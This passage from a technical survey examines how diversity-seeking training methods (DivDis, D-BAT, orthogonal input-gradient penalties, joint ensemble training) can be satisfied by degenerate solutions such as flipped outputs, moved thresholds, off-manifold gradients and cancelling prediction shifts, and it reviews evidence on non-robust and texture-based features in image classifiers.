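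The outcome also depends on which combinations of features the target data contain. In the theorem's target data, colour and shape never match, so the fully flipped rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every source and target input. No loss computed from those answers can distinguish the two rules. Target labels cannot distinguish them either, since both rules would score 100%. The rules differ only on other inputs, such as one with $c=s=1$ and $n=1$, which the shape rule labels 1 and the flipped rule labels 0. A high score on target data in which two features always conflict is therefore weak evidence that a head has learned the second feature.

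This ambiguity has led to a dispute about which loss is right. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information theoretically the wrong measure, citing a version of Lee and colleagues' square in which the target data fill only the two quadrants without source data. A horizontal and a vertical boundary then give opposite answers on every target point. If the first model uses the horizontal boundary, maximising disagreement selects the vertical one, while minimising mutual information selects a diagonal. The complete reversal here comes from a different feature, whereas in Lee and colleagues' adversary it comes from the same one. Both arguments are correct for their own example, because predictions on target data do not show whether a reversal came from the same feature or a different one.

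### When source and target data share the same nuisance values

Suppose instead that the source data contain every combination of $n$ and $r$ with both labels, and that the target data contain every combination of $n$, $r$, $c$ and $s$ equally often. Every head that fits the source data must now answer 0 when $c=s=0$ and 1 when $c=s=1$, whatever the nuisance bits are. It must therefore agree with the colour head on the half of the target data in which colour and shape match.

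Under D-BAT, the second head does best by giving the opposite output to the colour head on all of the other half. It then follows the shape rule, outputting 0 for $(1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$.

Mutual information leads to the same answer. Let $a$ be the proportion of $(1,0)$ inputs that the second head labels 1, and $b$ the proportion of $(0,1)$ inputs that it labels 1. Then

$$P(\text{label }1\mid c=1)=\frac{1+a}{2},\qquad P(\text{label }1\mid c=0)=\frac{b}{2}.$$

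The two heads' answers are independent only if these are equal, so $b=1+a$. Both proportions must lie between 0 and 1, so the only solution is $a=0$ and $b=1$. This solution is again the shape rule, and no other head reaches either optimum.

A head could recognise the half of the target inputs where colour and shape differ, because they never differ in the source data. But a head that flips the colour answer on exactly those inputs is a shape head, because its answer always matches the shape.

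It therefore helps to collect source and target data with the same cameras and processing, so that they differ only in how the candidate features combine. This does not rule out flipping, because real photographs contain far more than two nuisance bits, and a flexible network can single out an individual photograph by its details. Limiting how sharply a head's output can change between nearby inputs also makes flipping harder.

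### Signs of flipping in D-BAT's experiments

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen target set can introduce this shortcut, and they suspect it also contributed to one of their tuning results. The best weight on the disagreement term ranged from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, and larger networks needed smaller weights. They think this is because a large network can more easily overfit the target inputs and disagree on them without using a new feature. They also note that when the target data resemble the source data and the first model already does well on them, strong disagreement pushes the second model into errors, which is another reason to use a small weight. A small weight therefore doesn't prove that a network would otherwise have flipped its outputs.

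One of their experiments used "dominoes", images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a small photograph of a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. Both the digit and the vehicle predicted the label in the source data, but in the test data the digit was random and the vehicle determined the label. An ordinary network scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. When D-BAT used unlabelled target images like the test images, the better of its two models reached 73.3%. When the photographs in the target images came from other CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and cats, the better model reached 58.0%.

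Flipping is one possible cause of a drop like this. A second model could recognise that a photograph shows neither a car nor a truck, reverse its digit answer there, and keep reading the digit everywhere else. But a model that did only this would score 50% on the test images, which all show cars and trucks, so the second model must have learned something about vehicles. The drop may also occur because training a model to disagree about frogs and cats is a poor way to teach it to tell a car from a truck.

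Easily recognised target data lowered accuracy less in two similar experiments. When coats and dresses replaced the vehicles, accuracy was 94.8% with test-like target data and 89.0% with other kinds of clothing. With coloured digits, the figures were 90.2% and 90.1%, but the second came from an easier task with five digits instead of ten.

Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, is a harder test because its training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. Any visible trace of the hospital could serve as the bit $n$. Still, the better of two D-BAT models reached 93.1% accuracy with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from another hospital, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary model. Such a trace evidently does not force a flip. The disagreement weight of $10^{-6}$ was chosen using the average of both models' accuracy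 on labelled validation images, which would tend to rule out weights that made the second model reverse correct answers.

### Moved thresholds

A head can also use the same feature as the first head but change the threshold at which its output switches. This is possible when the source data leave a gap between the classes. Suppose the source photographs all show either lush grass or bare sand, while the target photographs are half grass, a quarter scrubland and a quarter sand. One background head groups scrubland with sand, and another groups it with grass. They fit the source data equally well and disagree on a quarter of the target data, although both use only the background and ignore the animal.

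The second head now answers "cow" on 75% of the target data. If both heads are fully confident, their mutual information is about 0.216, compared with 0.693 for two identical heads that split the data evenly. The second head's label-proportion term, measured against an even split, is about 0.131. With equal weights on the two terms, moving the threshold halves the total penalty from 0.693 to 0.347. An animal head would reduce it to zero if cows and camels were equally common on each background. DivDis's loss therefore favours the animal head, but training that fails to find the animal feature can still lower the loss by moving a threshold. The label-proportion term limits this only to the extent that the preset proportions are right for the target data, and there are no target labels to check them against.

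### Learner collusion

Outputs can drift apart in a similar way when several models share one loss. An *ensemble* is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. People usually train each member on its own loss and average the predictions afterwards. Training the average directly usually works worse, even though the average's accuracy is what matters. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to *learner collusion*, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average.

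Their analysis starts from a split of the ensemble's loss. For $M$ models with predictions $f_j$, average prediction $\bar f$ and correct value $y$, the squared error satisfies

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble loss}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_j (f_j-y)^2}_{\text{individual loss}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

For other losses, Jeffares and colleagues define diversity as the individual loss minus the ensemble loss. They show that, for any twice-differentiable loss, this difference still measures how far the members' predictions spread around the ensemble's prediction.

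Suppose the correct value is 10 and two models both predict 11. The individual loss is 1, the diversity is 0 and the ensemble loss is 1. If we add 5 to one prediction and subtract 5 from the other, they become 16 and 6. The individual loss rises to $(36+16)/2=26$, the diversity rises to 25, and the ensemble loss is still 1. By this measure the pair has become very diverse, although neither model has used any new information.

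Joint training doesn't undo the shifts. The derivative of the ensemble loss with respect to each prediction is $\tfrac{2}{M}(\bar f-y)$, which is the same for every member. In the example, both predictions therefore fall by the same amount until they reach 15 and 5. The ensemble is then correct, but each model is off by 5. Independent training would pull each prediction to 10.

To study the change from one regime to the other, Jeffares and colleagues weight the diversity term by a number $\beta$ and minimise the individual loss minus $\beta$ times the diversity. Independent training corresponds to $\beta=0$ and joint training to $\beta=1$. For two models that start at 11 and shift by $+k$ and $-k$, this objective is

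$$1+(1-\beta)k^2.$$

Below $\beta=1$, any shift raises the loss, but only slightly when $\beta$ is close to 1. At $\beta=1$, shifts don't change the loss. Above 1, the models can lower the loss without limit by shifting further apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that a similar breakdown occurs above 1 for a wide class of losses, including classification losses.

They looked for three symptoms in ensembles of small networks trained on four regression datasets:

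- **Excess diversity.** Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of $\beta$ and rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. The members then differed from one another far more than their average differed from the truth.
- **Constant biases.** The researchers subtracted from each model the average amount by which it exceeded the ensemble. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but at $\beta=1$ it typically removed about half of the diversity. In the example of 16 and 6, it would remove all of it.
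- **Dependence on every member.** They dropped a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the models at test time. This greatly increased the error near $\beta=1$ and had little effect elsewhere. Dropping one model from the pair at 16 and 6 raises the squared error from 1 to 36 or 16.

Removing constant biases left half of the diversity. Some of that could be genuine, and some could be shifts that vary between inputs, which the subtraction cannot detect. Collusion also does not always increase test error. On a dataset about Facebook posts, the error hardly changed with $\beta$, apparently because a single feature contained almost all of the predictive information, so real diversity would not have helped either.

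On ImageNet, independent training gave higher accuracy than joint training for all eight kinds of network that Jeffares and colleagues tried. The gap was smallest for three ResNet-34 networks (73.11% for independent training and 68.91% for joint) and largest for five SqueezeNets (56.25% and 42.69%). Poor optimisation could produce the same figures, so these results don't show what caused the gap.

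Collusion in this sense comes from a joint ensemble loss, which neither DivDis nor D-BAT uses. Both methods give every hypothesis its own classification loss on the source data, so a head that shifted its answers there would increase its own loss. The target data has no labels and so no individual classification loss, which is why the flips and moved thresholds described above are not penalized. The diagnostics for collusion only partly apply here. Comparing how often each head predicts each label can reveal a moved threshold, but it would miss the partial flip in the constructed example, where the labels are perfectly balanced.

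### Disputed causes and later remedies

Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random part of the ensemble in each training step, so that the models could not consistently cancel one another's errors. Diversity fell, but the ensemble did not improve, because each model trained on less of the data and became weaker. A partial mixture of the two losses worked better. In one set of experiments with small image networks, test loss was lowest at values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

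*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same mixture of joint and individual loss for a different reason. When an ensemble averages its models' probabilities, the joint loss weights each model's training signal on an example by that model's share of the total probability they give the correct answer. If two models give the correct answer probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the second receives only 2% of the signal, although it is the one that needs correcting. Making individual loss 10% of the objective raises that share to $0.9\cdot0.02+0.1\cdot0.5=6.8\%$. With $m$ models and a fraction $w$ of individual loss, no model's share can fall below $w/m$.

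They tested this by fine-tuning ensembles of eight adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to a frozen language model, on multiple-choice questions. With the model Qwen3-4B, purely joint training ended with an ensemble loss of 0.2610 on the training data. Adding 10% individual loss reduced this to 0.0199, and fully independent training reached 0.0039. Joint training therefore did worst on the loss it was directly minimising. This is a failure of optimisation, whereas Jeffares and colleagues blame the problems of joint training mostly on poor generalisation.

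The adapters had also become diverse in a meaningless way. With Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight gave the same answer letter on every question of one test. Each adapter alone had a higher loss than uniform guessing, although their average predicted well. Adding 10% individual loss almost eliminated the link between an adapter's identity and its answers, and it lowered the ensemble's loss on held-out questions from 0.6104 to 0.4271. With 16 adapters, the loss fell further, from 0.9596 to 0.3904. This change removes false diversity, but it may not make the adapters rely on different features, since eight good adapters could all use the same ones.

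Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, doubt that joint training is at fault. They decoded speech sounds from magnetic recordings of brain activity, combining many recordings of the same sound. Averaging the network's scores during training gave 64.1% balanced accuracy with groups of 100 recordings. Averaging the recordings first gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the predicted probabilities afterwards gave 11.3%. They also argue that diversity does not by itself reduce the ensemble's training loss, because when the ensemble's prediction is fixed, any increase in diversity raises the individual loss by the same amount.

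The objection is right that the joint loss does not reward cancelling shifts, as the formula with $k$ shows, so something else in training must produce them. The experiment is weaker evidence, because Özdogan and colleagues used one network for all the recordings. A constant shift in that network's scores would move every prediction in the same direction and could not cancel, so the simplest form of collusion was impossible.

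*Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) also found no harm when it tested real ensembles for learner collusion, comparing training with and without gradients passing through the ensemble's prediction. On one molecular property, the ensemble's error was 0.0190 with these gradients and 0.0191 without them, a difference well within the margin of error. Sharing a prediction during training is therefore not enough to cause collusion. The clearest cases occur when the loss depends almost entirely on the average, which lets individual members' outputs shift.

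## Orthogonal gradients in directions that natural data never take

The gradient methods compare classifiers at labelled training points and use no target data, so they don't reward a head for recognising target photographs and flipping its answers on them. But a classifier's input gradient has one component for every pixel, and most combinations of pixel changes never occur in photographs. Two classifiers can have orthogonal gradients because they respond differently to changes that never occur, and still agree on every photograph.

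### From local independence to right angles

Ross and colleagues call a classifier $f$ locally independent of another, $g$, at a training point $x$ if the small step from $x$ that increases $g$ the most leaves $f$ unchanged. The step must stay on the *data manifold*, the small part of the input space that natural data occupy, so the definition excludes changes that never occur.

Finding that step exactly would take a separate search for every training example, so they simplified twice. They treated the manifold as if it filled all the space around $x$, and they replaced the search with one small step along the gradient of $g$. To first order,

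$$f(x+\epsilon\nabla g(x)) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x),$$

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

Random noise leads to the same condition. Add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the input, with the same small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The outputs change by about $\nabla f\cdot\eta$ and $\nabla g\cdot\eta$. The covariance of these changes is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$, and their standard deviations are $\sigma\|\nabla f\|$ and $\sigma\|\nabla g\|$, so their correlation is

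$$\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla f\|\,\|\nabla g\|} = \cos(\nabla f,\nabla g).$$

The changes are jointly Gaussian, so zero correlation implies independence. Two classifiers with orthogonal gradients therefore respond independently to the noise, but this noise mostly pushes the input off the manifold.

This problem doesn't arise if the data can vary in every direction. In Ross and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstrations, the points fill patches of the plane with gaps between them. Two networks trained from different random starts learned practically the same boundary, while two trained with the penalty learned boundaries at right angles to each other. Both of these boundaries fitted the training points, but they disagreed in the gaps.

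The penalty also helped on some tabular datasets. In one test, Ross and colleagues trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and tested on the rest. They scored ensembles by AUC, the probability that an ensemble ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, but made no difference on a sonar dataset.

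Their most interesting case concerns deaths in intensive care. Ordinary networks treated high creatinine as a sign of slightly lower risk. This confused the two clinicians who looked at the models, because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. When the researchers trained two networks with the penalty, one of them associated high creatinine with higher risk. From the comparison, the clinicians learned that several measurements were signs of the same organ problems. People could recognise how the models differed, and the inputs were a short list of laboratory values and vital signs rather than thousands of pixels.

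Results on a dataset of mushrooms hint at this problem. The penalty reduced the average squared cosine between the models' gradients to 0, but their errors on a random test split still had a correlation of 0.9. The dataset records properties such as colour as groups of numbers in which one is 1 and the others are 0. Real mushrooms can't differ by an increase in every number in a group, so the models' gradients can differ in that direction without affecting predictions on real mushrooms. This is weak evidence, because the models classified the mushrooms almost perfectly and the correlation probably rests on few errors. On the harder split, the correlation was only 0.3.

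### Classifiers at right angles that never disagree

The smallest counterexample has two input dimensions. Suppose that every data point lies on the line $x_2=0$, and that two linear classifiers have the scores

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2,\qquad g(x)=x_1-x_2.$$

Their gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose dot product is $1-1=0$, so the squared cosine has its best possible value. But on the line both scores equal $x_1$, so the classifiers give the same answer, with the same confidence, on every data point.

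Real data are rarely this flat, but the classifiers still agree on most inputs if the data vary only slightly in $x_2$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent Gaussians centred on zero, with the standard deviation of $x_2$ equal to $s$ times that of $x_1$. The classifiers disagree when $|x_2|>|x_1|$, which has probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan s$. This is about 6% of the data for $s=0.1$ and about 0.6% for $s=0.01$, although the penalty is zero in both cases.

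The same trick works for any number of models, given enough spare dimensions. Let $M$ models share an on-manifold gradient $u$ of length 1, and let model $i$ add an off-manifold part $w_i$ at right angles to $u$. Then

$$(u+w_i)\cdot(u+w_j)=1+w_i\cdot w_j,$$

so the gradients are orthogonal if $w_i\cdot w_j=-1$ for every pair. The squared length of the sum of all the $w_i$ cannot be negative, which gives

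$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i w_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|w_i\|^2-M(M-1).$$

If the off-manifold parts are equally long, each must therefore have a length of at least $\sqrt{M-1}$. They can reach this minimum in $M-1$ spare dimensions if the $w_i$ point to the corners of an equilateral triangle for three models, a regular tetrahedron for four, and so on. Five models need a length of at least 2 and at least four spare dimensions.

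The Hadamard matrix from the counting argument gives an example with four models. Its rows are orthogonal and all begin with 1. Four classifiers with these rows as weights satisfy the penalty perfectly, but if the data vary only in the first coordinate, they are effectively the same classifier.

Training doesn't have to find such a neat arrangement, because sensitivity to noise is enough to make the gradients nearly orthogonal. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so if models share $u$, which has length 1, and each adds a random off-manifold part of length 3, their gradients have a cosine of about $1/(1+9)=0.1$ and a squared cosine of about 0.01.

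The plain dot product is harder to lower in this way, since it stays near 1 unless the off-manifold parts of the gradients oppose each other. When they do, it can fall without limit. For example, linear scores with gradients $(1,r)$ and $(1,-r)$ have a dot product of $1-r^2$. The classification loss doesn't penalize either change, because off-manifold sensitivity doesn't affect the training predictions.

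Ross and colleagues warn in their appendix that boundaries can be locally orthogonal yet equivalent in the dimensions that matter. In their example, the data lie on a curved surface in three-dimensional space, and the ordinary penalty produced boundaries that differed only slightly along the surface.

### What happened on the collages

The four-tile collages are a good test because their features are known exactly. The tiles show a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a house-number 0 or 1 from SVHN, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Only one tile is informative in each of the four test sets, so a model's scores show which tiles it uses.

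Teney and colleagues ran both gradient penalties on these images in 2022, without constraining the gradients to the manifold. The images were greyscale and 16 pixels wide. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model on each test set. The first row gives the accuracy of the same small network when only that tile predicted the label in training. The two approximate figures follow from the paper's averages.

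| Penalty and number of models | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on that tile's signal alone | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |
| Squared cosine, 8 models | 99.7 | 50.4 | about 52 | 50.2 |
| Dot product, 8 models | 99.5 | 53.5 | about 53 | 50.5 |
| Squared cosine, 1,024 models | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| Dot product, 128 models | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 |

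With eight models, accuracy on three tiles stayed at or near chance (50%) under both penalties. The researchers needed far more than 32 models before any of them learned to use something outside the digit, because each model relied on one pixel or a few, as plots of the input gradients showed. Teney and colleagues call these trivial solutions and compare them to adversarial examples.

Classifiers that each read a single pixel repeat the two-dimensional counterexample, rotated by 45 degrees. Take two neighbouring pixels in the stroke of a digit that are almost always equally bright. If one classifier reads the first pixel and another reads the second, their gradients are orthogonal, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. But the data lie along the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, where the two classifiers agree. A digit tile has 64 pixels at this size, so dozens of models could each read a different pixel before the penalty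 pushes one into another tile. A digit pixel does predict the label, which may or may not be enough to make it a meaningful feature, but two pixels of one stroke are hardly two different ways to predict the label.

Teney and colleagues had seen the same thing while developing their 2021 method. They first trained models one after another, and each new model used another pixel of the digit. None used a different part of the image, even after they had trained a very large number. They were surprised that training all the models in parallel worked better.

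The whole image has 256 pixels, and the 2022 paper estimates that the collages vary in only about 24 dimensions. If the manifold were flat, 233 models could have the same gradient along it and still have exactly orthogonal full gradients by differing in the other 232 dimensions. In the run with 1,024 models, the gradients could not all be non-zero and orthogonal, because 256 dimensions allow at most 256 such gradients. But their average squared cosine could still have been as low as 0.003, so even in that run the penalty put little pressure on models to use different tiles.

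With 128 models, the dot product finally came within 10 points of the attainable accuracy on every tile. But that is a lot of models for finding four features, and someone without labelled test sets would have to search all 128 for the few that use something other than the digit. With an added penalty on off-manifold gradients, as few as four models covered all four tiles.

### Two results for the same penalty

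The 53.5% on SVHN is far below the 82.1% that Teney and colleagues reported when they first published the method in 2021. They used the same tile, the same dot-product penalty and the same number of models. The gap of 28.6 points is almost five times the standard deviation across their five runs (6.0 points), so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

The 2022 paper doesn't discuss the gap, but its appendix lists several changes to the experiment. The researchers regenerated the collages with a smoother method of shrinking the images, evened out the local contrast, and replaced near-black pixels with faint noise. They wanted images that better fit the assumption of a smooth manifold. They also used a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 8 units instead of two layers of 16, and different training settings.

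The house numbers did not become harder to read, since a network trained on that tile's signal alone scored 92.4% in 2022, up from 89.7% in 2021. The faint noise also seems unlikely to be the cause. A pixel that never varies gives models an off-manifold direction in which they can differ without changing their predictions on the data, and noise slightly restricts this. Smoothing is a more likely cause because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which gives the models more interchangeable pixels within the same digit. The smaller network may also have contributed. These explanations are guesses, since neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

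The two papers' results are close when many models are trained. With 96 models, the 2021 method scored 84.7% on SVHN, 71.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, all within 0.2 points of the 2022 figures for 128 models. So the changes seem to have affected how many models the penalty requires more than the accuracy it can reach with enough of them. A user with a new dataset cannot know the required number in advance.

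### Different features whose gradients are not at right angles

The penalty can also discourage the kind of diversity it is meant to produce. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, define orthogonality by the features behind the input instead of by the input's coordinates. Two features are orthogonal in their sense if they are independent given the label and together determine the input through a smooth, reversible map. They give the objects and backgrounds of natural images as an example. They prove that two classifiers that each use one of these features need not have orthogonal input gradients.

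A smaller version of their counterexample needs three numbers: $h$ for the shape of an animal's head, $l$ for its legs and $b$ for the background. Given the label, the three are independent and equally informative. Suppose that a sensor records them in mixed form, as

$$x_1=h-b,\qquad x_2=l+2h-2b,\qquad x_3=b.$$

No information is lost, because $h=x_1+x_3$, $l=x_2-2x_1$ and $b=x_3$. An animal classifier with the score $h+l=-x_1+x_2+x_3$ has the gradient $(-1,1,1)$. Its squared cosine with the gradient of a background classifier, $(0,0,1)$, is $1/3$. Its squared cosine with the gradient of a classifier that uses only the head, $(1,0,1)$, is 0.

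The head and the background predict the label equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is lower for the head. The second classifier would then reuse half of what the first one uses and ignore the background. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen in a more general setting and note that a similar analysis covers the plain dot product.

The collages were an easy case because each tile has its own pixels, so classifiers that use different tiles automatically have orthogonal gradients. In ordinary photographs a bird can appear anywhere, so the same pixel can show feathers in one picture and water in another.

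Comparing gradients on a feature extractor's outputs doesn't solve the problem, because those outputs can also mix features. If the extractor is still training, it can even copy one feature into two channels, and each classifier can then use a different copy, as in the two-pixel example. Teney and colleagues warn of this and rule out fine-tuning a shared extractor with the penalty.

### Gradients against predictions on Waterbirds-CC

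Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of diversity on Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background always match in training. Their own implementation of the 2021 gradient method had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, no better than the 34.8% of an ensemble of models trained independently without a penalty. DivDis reached 82.4%.

The result is consistent with the geometry, because DivDis measures independence on real photographs, where off-manifold differences don't affect the measurement. Two heads like $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ would give identical answers on data along the line, so their mutual information would be as high as that of two copies of one head.

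But the comparison favours DivDis in two ways. Every method had only two models or heads, while the 2021 paper used between 8 and 96 on the collages and recommended using many. And only DivDis trained on target data, which included the mismatched birds and backgrounds that the source data lacked. DivDis's selection step explains little of the gap, since the same step raised the independent ensemble only to 36.0%.

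A fairer test would compute the gradient penalty on the same target photographs. This is possible because the penalty needs no labels, which is also why Ross and colleagues suggest extending it to partly labelled data. If the gap remained, the likely cause would be how the penalty measures difference.

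## Texture, pixel and adversarial features that do predict the label

DivDis and D-BAT measure disagreement on real photographs, so they don't reward differences that never show up in photographs. But two hypotheses can still use different features of natural images that both predict the label, even though neither feature is what people mean by the label. For example, cows and camels have different coats, and photographs of them may also differ in faint pixel patterns that a network can detect but a person can't see.

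### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these changes work by altering patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature $f$ as any function from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if

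$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that such changes can turn against the label is a *non-robust feature*.

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels, each on average 0.02 units brighter than normal for cows and 0.02 darker for camels, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single pixel barely predicts the label. But the sum of all the deviations from normal, divided by 100, has a mean of $\pm2$ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 toward the other animal's average reverses the mean and cuts accuracy to 2.3%.

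If one head reads half of these pixels and a second head reads the other half, each is right about 92% of the time, their gradients are orthogonal, and they disagree on about 14% of photographs. The heads therefore do differ on natural inputs, unlike $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ on a line, but nobody could see what the difference consists of.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features pointed to the right answer. They gave each image a new target class and altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target. To a person, the result looks like a set of mislabelled photographs, such as a dog with the label "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. The table gives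 test accuracy in per cent, for CIFAR-10 and for a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

With random targets, a little information about the new label may leak into the visible features, which could account for some of the accuracy. The last row rules this out as the main explanation. If every dog is relabelled "cat", a network can fit the training set by recognising dogs and labelling them cats, but it would then get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The CIFAR-10 network scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have relied heavily on patterns that people do not see, even though the visible objects also predicted the training labels.

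A head can therefore do well on new photographs without using any feature a person would point to. But non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular network's weights. Two heads can also differ in their bugs, but that kind of difference has little value because bugs don't predict the label.

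### Texture against shape

Texture is visible, but a network may rely on it much more than people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with *cue-conflict* images. They used a style-transfer algorithm to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for instance a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then sorted 1,280 such images into 16 categories. The *shape-bias score* is

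$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are answers that match the shape and answers that match the texture. The score ignores all other answers. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 22.1%.

Texture is also nearly enough to solve the original task. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that sees only patches of $9\times9$ pixels, too small to show an object's outline. On ImageNet, the correct label was among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. When they replaced the texture of every image with the style of a random painting and trained on the results, the patch model scored 10.0% and the full network 79.0%. So it is largely unclear from ImageNet's labels whether they refer to shapes or to small patches of surface. Training the full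 network on the painted images raised its shape-bias score to 81%.

More recent models vary widely. The table combines the ResNet-50 result with scores from Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (humans, Imagen, ViT-22B and OpenCLIP), and from *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) (the remaining three):

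| Classifier | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.99 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.87 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained on images with captions | 0.60 |
| CLIP ViT-L14, trained on images with captions | 0.59 |
| SigLIP-base, trained on images with captions | 0.48 |
| Swin-L, a transformer trained on labelled images | 0.36 |
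| ResNet-50 | 0.22 |

Wolff and colleagues raised OpenCLIP's score from 0.60 to 0.96 by blurring the test images, without retraining. The network could evidently already use shape, but fine detail often determined its answer. Blurring also lowered accuracy on the benchmark's distorted images from 0.78 to 0.72.

Researchers disagree about how far these scores measure reliance on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the cue-conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the images into a $3\times3$ grid and shuffled the pieces. With a $6\times6$ grid, which also breaks up the parts of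 objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. By this measure, the network relies more on local shapes, such as an ear or a hoof, than on texture, though it can also do without much of an object's overall layout.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that many of the hybrid images are hard for anyone to recognise, and that the ratio of shape to texture answers doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. On clearer images that each show a single cue, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is effectively no preference, and the large pretrained models OpenCLIP and DINOv2 preferred shape. These results show which cues a network can use, but not which it follows when cues conflict, which is exactly where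 hypotheses trained to be diverse disagree.

A high shape-bias score doesn't prove that a network recognises shapes, either. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, faint and colourless and gradually became clear, roughly as vision develops in children. Their most shape-biased ResNet-50 scored 0.94, compared with 0.32 after ordinary training on the same data. A version trained on ImageNet also identified 36.2% of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes in a separate test. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified only 14.3%, even though it does well on the cue-conflict test.

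The evidence from the second half of 2026 is mixed too. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several recent transformers could still separate objects from backgrounds when their textures were randomised. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders still mostly followed texture on small cue-conflict images, and that training them with guidance from language moved them towards shape. A given network may therefore take shape into account, but a new head may still not use it.

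### Two heads that both miss the animal

Suppose three features predict the label in the source photographs: the animal's shape $s$, its coat texture $t$, and a faint pixel pattern $p$. In the target photographs, which include shaggy Highland cattle and shorn camels, the three vary independently. The intended feature is the shape.

A coat head and a pattern head agree on half of the target data. Their predictions are independent and each head predicts both labels equally often, so both of DivDis's target terms are zero, as they are for a coat head and a shape head. The loss therefore doesn't favour the coat and shape pair. If coat and pattern are easier to learn, simplicity bias favours the coat and pattern pair, in which each head is right about half the time.

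D-BAT does not single out the shape either. If the first model uses the coat, the second should contradict it on every target photograph except those where all three features match, because the source labels fix the answer for those. The best second model therefore follows the shape and pixel pattern when they match and reverses the coat's answer when they don't. This rule treats shape and pixel pattern identically, so it is right about each on 75% of the target data.

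Collecting source and target data with the same cameras makes flipped outputs harder to learn, but it doesn't stop a head from using the coat or the pattern. Both appear in the photographs of each animal and predict the label in the source data, so a head can learn to use them directly. A third head might find the shape, as extra heads found extra tiles in the collages, but there may be a great many other predictive patterns that heads would learn first.

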